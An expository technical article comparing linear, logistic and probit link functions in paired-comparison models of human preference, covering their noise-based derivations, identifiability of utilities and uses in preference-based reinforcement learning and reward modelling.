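# Linear and logistic link functions in models of human preference

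## What is a link function, and how do the linear and logistic ones differ?

In a model of human preference, a link function converts the difference in value between two options into the probability that a person picks the first. Researchers need one because people often find it easier to compare options than to score them. A taster who would struggle to grade a wine out of 100 can usually say which of two glasses is nicer, but may reverse that answer the next day, especially if the wines are close in quality. The link function describes how such reversals become less likely as the difference in value grows. The simplest is the linear link, a straight line. The most widely used is the logistic link, an S-shaped curve from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

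### Two examples of pairwise data

Data on preferences can come from paired comparisons, as when wine-tasters compare brands of chardonnay two at a time (Agresti, 1992). *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) reports a food test in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three different diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred the pork from diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second judge preferred it in seven of ten. In a larger test of four versions of one product, also reported by Bradley, tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80 per cent. The test did not record how much better version 2 tasted, so any estimate of the size of the difference has to be derived from that percentage using a link function.

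In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues collected the same kind of data about simulated robots. A person watched two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average. With 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give, the researchers trained a simulated robot called Hopper to perform one backflip after another and land upright each time. People can recognise a good backflip, though it is not obvious how to write a formula for one.

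### Utility, return and Δ

The utility of an option is an unobserved number that measures how good the option is to the person judging. In the robot case, the option is a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) or a short segment of one. Each step earns a reward, and the sum of these rewards, called the return, serves as the utility. Some researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them up. Christiano and colleagues did not, which amounts to assuming that the viewer does not mind when in the clip the good behavior occurs. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) formally assume that the user's satisfaction with a trajectory is a sum of contributions from its individual state–action pairs.

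Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of the two options and let Δ = u₁ − u₂ be the utility difference. A link function F gives the choice probability:

P(first option chosen) = F(Δ)

This is a substantive claim about people, whatever the shape of F. Two clips with returns of 101 and 100 must produce the same choice frequencies as two clips with returns of 1 and 0. Adding a constant to every utility therefore changes no probability. Koyejo states the rule that only utility differences matter in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, and notes that reinforcement learning researchers use the word "reward" for what choice modellers call utility.

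The definition of Δ depends on what people compare. For whole trajectories or clips, Δ is usually the difference in returns. For two actions a₁ and a₂ in the same state s, it can be the difference in action values, Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a fixed policy. The advantage of an action is its action value minus V(s), the expected return from that state under the policy. V(s) is the same for both actions, so it cancels, and the difference in advantages equals the difference in action values. For two chatbot answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, Δ is the difference in scores, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), where r is a reward model that assigns one number to each complete answer.

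*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative to return as the utility of a trajectory. It uses regret, which adds up how far each action fell short of the best available one. A robot that starts in a bad position and then does everything right has a low return but no regret. Someone judging clips would rate this one highly if they looked at the quality of the decisions, but not if they looked at the results. Replacing return with regret changes Δ but not F, so a model can be wrong about Δ or F separately.

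### Conditions and formulas

Kaufmann and colleagues list two minimal conditions on a link function F. It must increase with Δ, so that a better option is more likely to be chosen. It must also satisfy F(−Δ) = 1 − F(Δ), because swapping the two options' labels flips the sign of Δ and the two choice probabilities must add up to one. Setting Δ = 0 gives F(0) = 1/2, so equally good options are equally likely to be chosen. If "first" refers to a place on the screen, the second condition also rules out a viewer who favours whichever clip appears on the left.

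Many curves meet these conditions. Four of them recur in the literature:

- Noiseless step: F(Δ) = 1 if Δ > 0, 1/2 if Δ = 0, and 0 if Δ < 0.
- Linear link: F(Δ) = 1/2 + cΔ, cut off at 0 and 1.
- Logistic link: F(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)).
- Probit link: F(Δ) = Φ(kΔ), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution.

The step describes a judge who never errs. The constants c, β and k set how steeply the other curves rise, and so how reliable the judge is. As the sensitivity β falls towards zero, the logistic link flattens towards a probability of 1/2 everywhere, and as β grows it approaches the step. Some authors write the logistic link with a temperature, 1/β, instead. The steepness is meaningful only relative to the units of utility, since doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Novoseller and colleagues can therefore set c = 1 in their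 linear link by absorbing the slope into the rewards.

A linear link with slope c gives values outside the range from 0 to 1 once the utility difference Δ exceeds 1/(2c) in either direction. Kaufmann and colleagues clip the line there, so it is flat beyond the cut-off and no longer strictly increasing. Novoseller and colleagues instead assume that Δ never leaves the valid range. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2018) confines every utility to the interval from 0 to 1 and uses (1 + u₁ − u₂)/2, which is the linear link with c = 1/2 and always stays between 0 and 1. The restriction is more severe for trajectories. If a trajectory has 50 steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, returns can differ by as much as 50, so a linear link that never clips must have a slope of at most 0.01. One extra unit of reward then changes the choice probability by at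 most one percentage point. The logistic link needs no such limit because it approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them.

Bradley and Terry wrote their model without an explicit S-curve. Each item has a positive worth π, and the first item wins with probability π₁/(π₁ + π₂). If utility is the logarithm of worth, this expression becomes the logistic link with β = 1. In the food test with four versions, the fitted worths of versions 2 and 1 are 0.519 and 0.108, so Δ = log(0.519/0.108) ≈ 1.57 and the model gives version 2 a winning probability of 0.83. The observed share was 0.80, which differs because the worths were fitted to all the pairs together.

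Here "linear link" refers only to the straight-line shape of F, but "linear" has other meanings in related work. Older statistical writing, following H. A. David's 1963 book on paired comparisons, uses "linear model" for any model in which the choice probability depends on a difference of merits. As Bradley points out, the Bradley–Terry model is linear in that sense, and so is the probit model. Machine learning papers also use "linear rewards" to mean rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which can be combined with any link.

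### The curves at equal slope

To compare the shapes of the curves, we first need to give them the same slope at some point, and Δ = 0 is the natural choice. The slope of the logistic link is βF(1 − F), which equals β/4 at zero. A logistic link with β = 1 therefore has the same slope there as a linear link with c = 1/4 and a probit link with k ≈ 0.627.

| Δ | Linear (c = 1/4) | Probit (k ≈ 0.627) | Logistic (β = 1) |
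|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.623 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.895 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.982 |

For close pairs the curves are nearly the same. A series expansion of the logistic link around zero shows why:

F(Δ) = 1/2 + Δ/4 − Δ³/48 + …

The first two terms of the logistic link's Taylor series around Δ = 0 are the linear link. The symmetry condition removes the squared term, so the links first differ in the cubic term, which is tiny when Δ is small. They stay within about one percentage point of each other until the better option wins roughly 69 per cent of the time. The gap then widens to its maximum of 12 points at Δ = 2, where the linear link reaches 1, and narrows again as the logistic link approaches 1.

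How easily judgements can distinguish the two links depends on the utility difference Δ between the options. Suppose an experimenter knew the utilities. At Δ = 0.5, it would take well over 100,000 judgements of the same pair before the difference between the linear link's 0.625 and the logistic link's 0.622 exceeded two standard errors. At Δ = 2, the worse option wins about one time in eight under the logistic link and never under the linear link. If the logistic link is correct, twenty judgements would probably include at least one win for the worse option, which would be enough to rule out the linear link at that slope.

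The links also differ in how much an extra unit of utility raises the winning probability. Under the linear link, the increase is the same everywhere up to the cut-off. Under the logistic link, the increase shrinks as the probability approaches 1. Going from 50 to 51 per cent takes a change in Δ of 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 per cent takes a change of 0.70. Under the linear link, both steps take 0.04.

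Papers do not always give the two links the same slope, so comparing their printed formulas can mislead. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues uses a slope of 1/2 for the linear link and 1/4 for the logistic link. At Δ = 1 these give probabilities of 1 and 0.731, which makes the linear judge look far more dependable, but most of that difference comes from the doubled slope. The experiments of Ailon and colleagues contain the same mismatch. In one of their settings, the best option has a mean utility of 0.8 and the others 0.2. If those utilities are treated as fixed, the best option beats a rival with probability 0.80 under their linear link and 0.646 under their logistic one. A logistic link with the matching sensitivity, β = 2, would give 0.769. So about 12 of the 15 percentage points separating the two conditions come from noisier judgements, and only 3 come from the shape of the curve.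 The mismatch does not undermine their comparison of algorithms within each condition, but it would mislead anyone who compared regret across the two conditions and attributed the difference to the S-shape.

Matching the two slopes at Δ = 0 is a convention. A straight line fitted mostly to lopsided pairs would have a lower slope. For example, a line with c = 0.19 reproduces the logistic value at Δ = 2 almost exactly, but gives 0.595 instead of 0.622 at Δ = 0.5. The near-agreement in the table holds for close pairs on a shared scale, and no straight line follows the S-curve over its whole length.

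### Where the links came from

The probit link is the oldest of the three noisy links. It comes from *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) by Louis Thurstone, a Chicago psychologist who studied how people compare things such as weights, handwriting specimens and children's drawings. Thurstone started from the fact that an observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an object makes fluctuates, and he defined his psychological scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve. The simplest version, his Case V, assumes that all objects fluctuate equally, which gives the probit link.

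According to Bradley, Ernst Zermelo seems to have been the first to propose the logistic link, in 1929, for chess competition; Bradley and Terry arrived at it in 1952, and L. R. Ford did so independently in 1957. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same form from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Luce's rule also covers choices among more than two options. Elo chess ratings work on the same principle, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance of a win.

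Bradley reported that the probit and logistic models give very similar results in applications, citing a 1958 comparison using test data on typewriter carbon papers. He worked with the logistic model for convenience, because more extensions of it existed, so his choice doesn't show which curve human judgements follow.

The linear link entered machine learning through dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly offers two options and sees only which one wins. For example, a search engine might blend the results of two ranking methods and record which results people click. Ailon and colleagues, in a paper first published in 2014, used the linear link because it lets existing algorithms treat wins and losses as numerical rewards. Novoseller and colleagues applied it to trajectories and proved what was, to their knowledge, the first guarantee of its kind for reinforcement learning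 from preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues name the linear and logistic links as the two most common, and note that link functions in general are popular mainly in theoretical work.

The logistic link is the default in applied reward modelling. Christiano and colleagues used it for their robots, but assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, reasoning that people make some mistakes however much better one option is. Their effective link is 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + exp(−Δ)), which still equals 1/2 at zero but never rises above 0.95. Recent work keeps the basic logistic form. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) fits the Bradley–Terry model to pairs of clips of a simulated robot arm, judged by a vision-language model instead of a person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls Bradley–Terry the classical model for chatbots and describes reward-model training as logistic regression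 on reward differences. It defends the model as a local approximation that yields a simple loss, and says this does not mean that human values are literally logistic.

One exception to this default is *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots trained without the Bradley–Terry loss. A single network takes both videos as input and predicts which one is preferred, without first scoring each separately. In the developers' comparison on unfamiliar data, this change raised a measure of how well the model ranked trajectories from 0.325 to 0.655. The developers attribute the gain mainly to comparing the two videos directly, so the result is evidence against scoring each video in isolation but has little bearing on whether the link function should be linear or logistic.

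## What does each link assume about the noise in human judgement?

The standard explanation for inconsistent choices is the random utility model, in which a person perceives each option's utility with a random error added and picks the option with the larger total. The distribution of the errors determines the link function, so choosing a link means making an assumption about the errors.

### From noise to link

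Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the errors on the two options. The person picks the first option when u₁ + ε₁ > u₂ + ε₂. Moving the utilities to one side and the errors to the other gives ε₂ − ε₁ < u₁ − u₂, and the right-hand side is the utility difference Δ. Therefore:

P(first option chosen) = P(ε₂ − ε₁ < Δ) = F(Δ)

So F is the cumulative distribution of the noise difference ε₂ − ε₁, and its slope at any Δ is the probability density of that difference at Δ. If one wine is better by 1 unit, the taster gets the pair wrong only when the errors favour the worse wine by more than 1 unit.

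When the errors are independent and share one distribution, swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so their difference is symmetric around zero and F(−Δ) = 1 − F(Δ). An error common to both options cancels, so a taster with a cold who marks both wines down by the same amount still makes the same choice.

Normal errors give the probit link. If each error has standard deviation σ, the difference is normal with standard deviation σ√2, so F(Δ) = Φ(Δ/(σ√2)).

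The logistic link follows from errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail and cumulative distribution exp(−e^(−βx)). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give a derivation that runs as follows:

1. Define each option's worth as πᵢ = exp(βuᵢ). The total uᵢ + εᵢ then falls below x with probability exp(−πᵢe^(−βx)).
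2. Differentiating gives the density of the first total at x, which is βπ₁e^(−βx) exp(−π₁e^(−βx)).
3. The first option wins at x if the second total is lower, which has probability exp(−π₂e^(−βx)). The product is βπ₁e^(−βx) exp(−(π₁ + π₂)e^(−βx)).
4. That product equals π₁/(π₁ + π₂) times the density of a Gumbel total with worth π₁ + π₂. Any density integrates to one, so the winning probability is π₁/(π₁ + π₂), or 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)).

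The linear link requires a noise difference that is uniform on an interval centred on zero. On the interval from −a to a, the cumulative distribution is (Δ + a)/(2a) = 1/2 + Δ/(2a), so the slope is c = 1/(2a). Kaufmann and colleagues describe their linear link, (1 + Δ)/2 with clipping, as the cumulative distribution of a uniform variable on the interval from 0 to 1. The interval should run from −1 to 1, because a noise difference between 0 and 1 would always favour the second option, and a person facing two equally good options would never pick the first.

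Researchers often choose Gumbel noise for convenience, usually because it approximates normal noise and has useful analytic properties (*Gibbs Sampling with People*, 2020). *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) applies the same assumption to choices between lotteries, where independent Gumbel errors give a logistic link in the difference between the lotteries' expected utilities.

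The mathematics is the same whether the noise comes from mistakes or from something else, such as differences in taste. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) treats the noise as error, so the goal is to predict which option has the higher true utility, even when a noisy respondent would pick the other. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, the noise term also covers differences in taste between participants, which a learner might not want to remove.

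### Independent errors cannot give a linear link

The probit and logistic links both follow from adding an independent error to the value of each option, with the errors for the two options drawn from the same distribution. No error distribution produces the linear link this way.

The proof uses the characteristic function of a random variable X, φ(t) = E[exp(itX)], which determines the distribution of X. For independent variables, the characteristic function of a sum is the product of the separate functions. Reversing the sign of a variable replaces its characteristic function with the complex conjugate. If ε₁ and ε₂ are independent with the same characteristic function φ, their difference therefore has the characteristic function |φ(t)|², which is never negative. But a uniform variable on the interval from −a to a has the characteristic function sin(at)/(at), which equals −2/(3π), or about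 −0.21, at t = 3π/(2a). So ε₁ − ε₂ cannot be uniform on such an interval for any a, and the result holds for every slope c.

There is a possible loophole. Novoseller and colleagues assume that Δ never leaves the valid range, so their link has to be straight only over the differences that actually occur. Perhaps independent errors could produce a curve that is straight near zero and bends further out. They cannot. If each error has density f, the slope of the link at Δ is

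F′(Δ) = ∫ f(x) f(x + Δ) dx,

which measures how much the density overlaps with a copy of itself shifted by Δ. Since 2pq ≤ p² + q² for any two numbers, the overlap is at most ∫ f(x)² dx, the slope at zero. Equality would require f(x) = f(x + Δ) for every x, and a density that repeated itself forever could not have a total area of one. (If ∫ f(x)² dx is infinite, the slope is unbounded near zero, which also rules out a straight line.) With independent, identically distributed errors, then, the link is always steepest at zero and has no straight stretch around it.

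Two uniform errors show the bend clearly. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) includes independent uniform noise among its cases, and one might expect this to give the linear link. The difference between two such errors has a triangular density, because small differences can arise in more ways than large ones. If each error is uniform over an interval of length L, then

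F(Δ) = 1/2 + Δ/L − Δ²/(2L²) for Δ between 0 and L.

With L = 4, the curve has a slope of 1/4 at zero. At Δ = 2 it reaches 0.875, close to the logistic link's 0.881 and well below the linear link's 1.

### What does produce a linear link

A linear link can come from a single error on the comparison. Suppose a person perceives Δ exactly but picks the first option only if Δ exceeds a threshold, which varies from one judgement to the next and is uniform between −a and a. The person then picks the first option with probability 1/2 + Δ/(2a). A uniform error added to the perceived difference has the same effect. Researchers also use other distributions for a single comparison error. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) adds one normal error to the utility difference, which gives a probit link.

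The difference between the two errors is also uniform if a person knows one option's utility exactly and perceives the other's with uniform error. This might describe someone comparing new items with a familiar standard, but it is harder to defend when both options are unfamiliar clips.

A linear link can also come from independent noise that is not an added error. Imagine that a judge puts each answer to a pass-or-fail test, and that the answers pass independently with probabilities u₁ and u₂. The judge picks the one that passes and flips a coin if both or neither do. The first answer then wins with probability

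u₁(1 − u₂) + ½[u₁u₂ + (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)] = 1/2 + (u₁ − u₂)/2,

which is the linear link that Ailon and colleagues used. Now change the rule so that the judge repeats the test until exactly one answer passes. The first answer wins with probability proportional to u₁(1 − u₂), and the result is a Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's worth is its odds of passing. Hamilton and colleagues trace this second version to David Andrich, who derived it in 1978 from the Rasch model of test scores. For answers that pass 80 and 20 per cent of the time, the coin-flip rule gives the better one a winning probability of 0.80, and repeating the test gives 0.94. The two judges run the same test and differ only in how they handle ties. They also imply different scales of utility, since the first link is linear in the probability of passing and the second is logistic in its log-odds.

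### Pairwise data do not single out Gumbel noise

A logistic link does not prove that the errors are Gumbel, because a single comparison error with a logistic distribution, or some other independent errors, would produce the same choices. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) worked out how far choices can identify the noise when the errors are independent and share one distribution.

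Pairwise data can identify only the distribution of the difference between two errors, and different error distributions can produce the same distribution of differences. The simplest example is a mirror-image Gumbel distribution, with its long tail on the left, which gives the same logistic differences as the Gumbel. Yellott also cites a 1964 result by R. G. Laha, who constructed an error distribution that is neither Gumbel nor its mirror image but still has logistic differences, though Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a paper on reward models for chatbots, attributes the Bradley–Terry model to Gumbel-distributed quality scores, but its proof assumes only that the score difference is logistic, which is enough for pairwise data.

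The normal distribution is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum or difference of two independent variables is normal, both variables must be normal. So if the probit link held exactly and the errors were independent, the errors would have to be normal. Yellott points out that Thurstone seems to have assumed this in 1927, nine years before Cramér proved it.

Choices among three options can distinguish error distributions that give the same predictions for every pair. For three products with worths 2, 1 and 1, Gumbel errors and mirror-image Gumbel errors both imply that the best product beats either rival two times in three. When a person chooses among all three, the best product's probability is 0.50 with Gumbel errors and 0.533 with the mirror-image errors. That gap would reach two standard errors after about 900 three-way choices. Yellott proved that, among independent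 and identically distributed errors, only Gumbel errors match the Bradley–Terry model's extension to three options. The distinction matters if a learner predicts which of several answers a person would pick, but not if it uses pairwise data only to predict other pairs.

Yellott also found a condition that identifies Gumbel noise. Suppose someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. If the errors are independent and identically distributed, this holds in general only when they are Gumbel.

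If the errors on different options can be correlated, adding the same disturbance to every option changes none of the choices. Choice data therefore cannot reveal a shared disturbance, no matter how much data there is or how many options people choose from.

### Other routes to the logistic curve

Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations of the Bradley–Terry model, many of which do not mention noise. The best known starts from Luce's axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. If each option's worth π is its probability of being chosen from the full set, the odds within any pair must equal the ratio of the two worths, so the first option is chosen over the second with probability π₁/(π₁ + π₂). The resulting utilities are unique up to an added constant (*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, 2020).

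The theorem also requires every choice probability between two options to be above zero, a condition that *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) lists as Positivity. A linear link breaks this condition beyond the cut-off. It also conflicts with the axiom before the cut-off, because the axiom makes odds multiply. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then under the axiom A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1, but the linear link gives 11 to 1.

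Another derivation, published by W. A. Thompson and J. Singh in 1967, models a sensation as the result of many small random stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, it tends towards a normal distribution, which gives the probit link. If it is the largest of them, then for many common kinds of stimulus it tends towards a Gumbel distribution, which gives the logistic link. So a viewer's comparisons of clips would be closer to probit if they judged each clip by its overall quality, and closer to logistic if they judged it by its most striking moment.

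The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain response times as well as choices, treats a decision as gathering evidence until there is enough. The evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average drift of vΔ per second towards the better option and a variance of σ² per second. The person chooses the first option when the evidence reaches +θ and the second when it reaches −θ. The probability of reaching +θ first is

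1/(1 + exp(−2vθΔ/σ²)),

a logistic link with β = 2vθ/σ². A more cautious person sets θ higher, takes longer and makes fewer errors. The exact logistic form depends on v being the same on every trial. If attention varies, the result is an average of logistic curves with different slopes.

Economists derive the same curve from rational inattention. A person can learn about the options before choosing, but each unit of information, measured as a reduction in entropy, lowers their utility by λ. The best strategy is to learn imperfectly and choose option i with probability proportional to exp(uᵢ/λ), if the options looked equally promising beforehand. This is a logistic link with β = 1/λ. If one option looked better at the start, the curve shifts towards it and F(0) is no longer 1/2.

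The logistic link can also be derived from maximum entropy, which means choosing the probabilities that satisfy a constraint while assuming as little else as possible. In the version Hamilton and colleagues describe, each item's expected number of wins must equal its observed number. Kaufmann and colleagues cite another version, by Jeon and co-authors, in which the person's average reward must come within a fixed margin of the best possible. Luce doubted that maximum entropy applied to choice.

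The number of derivations is weak evidence that people follow the logistic curve. Several are restatements of one another, as Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge, and the maximum-entropy arguments reflect the modeller's caution more than how people think. The psychological derivations are more useful because they give β a meaning. It reflects a person's caution in the drift-diffusion model and the effort that attention takes under rational inattention, so it should change when annotators hurry or the task gets harder. None of these derivations shows how real people err, and experiments have to test that.

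### Errors on easy comparisons

The links differ most on pairs in which one option is much better. Under the linear link, errors stop once Δ reaches 1/(2c). Under the logistic link, the error rate is 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). For large Δ this is close to exp(−βΔ), so with β = 1 each extra unit of utility cuts errors by about 63 per cent but never removes them. Probit errors also never reach zero, but they shrink much faster. The table gives the probability of choosing the worse option, with the three pure links scaled to have a slope of 1/4 at zero. The last column mixes in random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did.

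| Δ | Linear | Probit | Logistic | Logistic with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10.5% | 11.9% | 15.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 0 | 0.00003% | 0.03% | 5.03% |

Neither link on its own allows for a constant rate of carelessness. Someone who looks away from the screen or presses the wrong key will sometimes choose a fall over a perfect backflip. Christiano and colleagues allow for such lapses by assuming that some answers are random, which leaves a 5 per cent error rate on even the easiest pairs. In the random utility model, this would require errors large enough to overwhelm any difference in utility, which no ordinary noise distribution provides. It is simpler to assume that the person sometimes answers without comparing the options.

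The same adjustment works for a linear link. Replacing F with 0.05 + 0.9F leaves the middle of the curve straight and flattens it at 0.05 and 0.95. The 10 per cent figure was an assumption, and the right rate presumably depends on the people and the task.

### Noise and the length of a trajectory

For trajectories, a link function also implies how noise depends on length. Suppose one robot earns 0.1 more reward than another at every step. The difference in return is then 1 after 10 steps, 5 after 50 and 10 after 100. Under a logistic link with β = 1, a person prefers the better robot with probability 0.731, 0.993 and 0.99995 respectively. The person therefore chooses the worse robot more than a quarter of the time after 10 steps, but only about once in 22,000 comparisons after 100.

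The predicted improvement is steep because the difference in return grows tenfold while the noise stays the same size. Constant noise would make sense if the person added up the rewards perfectly and erred only when giving the final answer. It makes less sense if they misjudge individual steps. Independent errors at each step would partly cancel, so the spread of their total would grow with the square root of the number of steps. If the person instead judged the average quality per step with a fixed error, the noise in the total would grow in proportion to the number of steps, and extra steps would not help. The last two columns below show these two cases, both starting from 0.731 at 10 steps. The square-root case uses normal errors.

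| Steps | Δ | Logistic (β = 1) | Linear (c = 1/200) | Noise grows with √steps | Noise grows with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.505 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.525 | 0.916 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.550 | 0.974 | 0.731 |

At 100 steps, if errors at each step were independent, the person would be wrong in about one of 39 comparisons. A learner that assumed the fixed-noise logistic link would assign those mistakes a very low probability.

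With a fixed slope, the linear link has the opposite problem, because it assumes too much noise in judgements of short trajectories. If rewards at a single step can differ by up to 1, the slope can be at most 1/200 to avoid clipping over 100 steps. The noise difference must then range from −100 to 100 even for short trajectories. A robot that was better by the maximum amount at each of 10 steps would win only 55 per cent of the time, although almost anyone could see that it was better. Setting the slope to c = 1/(2n) for trajectories of n steps avoids this. The probability of winning then depends on the average difference per step, and an average difference of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.55 at every length.

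*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* makes a related criticism of the Bradley–Terry model, that multiplying every utility by ten changes the predicted probabilities but not the order of preference. The same is true of any link with a fixed steepness, including the paper's own probit link. Rescaling β or c once can correct for a change of units, but a dataset that mixes short and long trajectories needs an assumption about how noise grows with length.

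Some experimental designs largely avoid the issue. Novoseller and colleagues give every trajectory in a task the same number of steps, so a single slope can serve for all of them. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, so their lengths differ by at most a factor of two. Their allowance for random answers also caps the effect of fixed noise. It changes the logistic probabilities for 50 and 100 steps to 0.944 and 0.950, so an error on a long clip is no longer nearly impossible under the model.

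## What can choice frequencies reveal about utilities, and about the link itself?

A learner observes choice frequencies and has to infer utilities from them. Identifiability concerns how much it could infer with unlimited data, when every observed frequency equals the true choice probability. This depends mainly on what the learner assumes about the noise.

### Utilities under a known link

Suppose the learner knows the link, including its steepness. Wherever F is strictly increasing, each probability p corresponds to exactly one utility difference, F⁻¹(p):

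- Linear: Δ = (p − 1/2)/c
- Probit: Δ = Φ⁻¹(p)/k
- Logistic: Δ = log(p/(1 − p))/β

If people choose one wine over another 80 per cent of the time, the linear, probit and logistic links give utility differences of 1.20, 1.34 and 1.39 respectively, when each link is scaled to have a slope of 1/4 at zero.

The learner turns differences into utilities by setting one option's utility to zero and adding up differences along a chain of comparisons. The choice of zero is arbitrary, so utilities are identifiable only up to an added constant. Two options can be placed on the same scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If tasters compare wines only with wines and cheeses only with cheeses, each group has its own constant, and no amount of such data will show whether the best cheese beats the best wine. The same problem arises in reward models for chatbots, because annotators compare answers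 to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

In practice nobody knows the steepness in advance, so we can measure utility only in units of noise. Fixing β = 1 defines one unit as the gap at which the better option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. This makes it hard to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Someone with the same utilities as our first taster but half the sensitivity would pick the better wine 67 per cent of the time instead of 80. A learner that assumed β = 1 for both would wrongly conclude that the second taster's preference was half as strong.

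### Why errors carry the size of a preference

If a person always chooses the option with the higher utility, their choices reveal only the order of the utilities. For example, if they always choose A over B and B over C, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit the choices, but so do 2, 1.99 and 0, or any other numbers in the same order.

The flat parts of the linear link create the same problem for large gaps. With c = 1/4, an option that is better by 2 units or more always wins, so gaps of 2 and 200 produce identical data. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, illustrate this with money. A person always takes six cents over five and $5,000 over nothing. Reading equal frequencies as equal utility differences would make the extra cent worth as much as the $5,000. They quote an old rule from psychophysics that differences noticed equally often are equal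 "unless noticed always or never".

Under the linear link, a learner can use intermediate options to measure gaps that fall on the flat parts. Suppose A is better than C by 3 units and B lies halfway between them. A always beats C, but A beats B 87.5 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, so the learner recovers two gaps of 1.5 and adds them. If nothing lies between A and C, the learner can infer only that the gap is at least 2. The logistic link has no flat parts, so in principle one pair is always enough. At Δ = 8, however, the worse option wins about once in 3,000 comparisons, so a learner with a few hundred judgements would also have little more than a lower bound.

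The data reflect the size of a preference only through the error rate, and the link determines how the learner converts that rate into a size. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time. Under the linear link, the gap between A and B is 4.0 times the gap between B and C. Under the logistic link, it is 5.4 times. An agent that maximises expected utility should therefore swap B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of getting A is above 20 per cent under the linear link, or above 16 per cent under the logistic link. The observed choices are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed noise.

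### Three options can separate the links

If the link is unknown, a single pair says nothing about it, because every noisy link has some Δ that gives the observed probability. Comparing A with B and B with C does not help either, since the learner can choose the two gaps separately. The third comparison, A with C, adds a constraint, because its gap must be the sum of the other two:

P(A beats C) = F(F⁻¹(P(A beats B)) + F⁻¹(P(B beats C)))

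The steepness cancels out of this formula, so the links can be compared without first matching their slopes. The table shows how often A should beat C when A beats B as often as B beats C.

| Link | Both shares are 0.7 | Both shares are 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Probit | 0.853 | 0.954 |
| Linear | 0.900 | 1.1 (impossible) |

Suppose A is chosen over B with a share of 0.7, and B over C with the same share. The logistic link multiplies the odds, so A beats C with odds of 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or a probability of about 0.84. The linear link adds each share's distance above one half, which gives 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. If both shares are 0.8, the linear link gives 1.1, which is not a valid probability. If utility differences must stay within the valid range, as Novoseller and colleagues assume, these two shares rule out the linear link even without a comparison of A with C.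 If the link is instead clipped at 1, it implies that A always beats C, and a single win for C would refute it.

Even if the learner knew the first two shares were exactly 0.7, it would need roughly 120 to 170 judgements of A against C for the gap between 0.845 and 0.9 to reach two standard errors. Separating the logistic link from the probit by the same criterion would take about 8,000 judgements.

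### The cycle test

The same reasoning works for any number of options. Around a closed loop of comparisons, the utility differences must sum to zero, because the loop ends at the option where it began. For three options:

F⁻¹(P(A beats B)) + F⁻¹(P(B beats C)) + F⁻¹(P(C beats A)) = 0

For any three options A, B and C, the utility differences A − B, B − C and C − A sum to zero. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore sum to 3/2 under the linear link, while under the logistic link their odds must multiply to 1. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.155 satisfy the logistic condition, up to rounding, but not the linear one, because they sum to 1.555.

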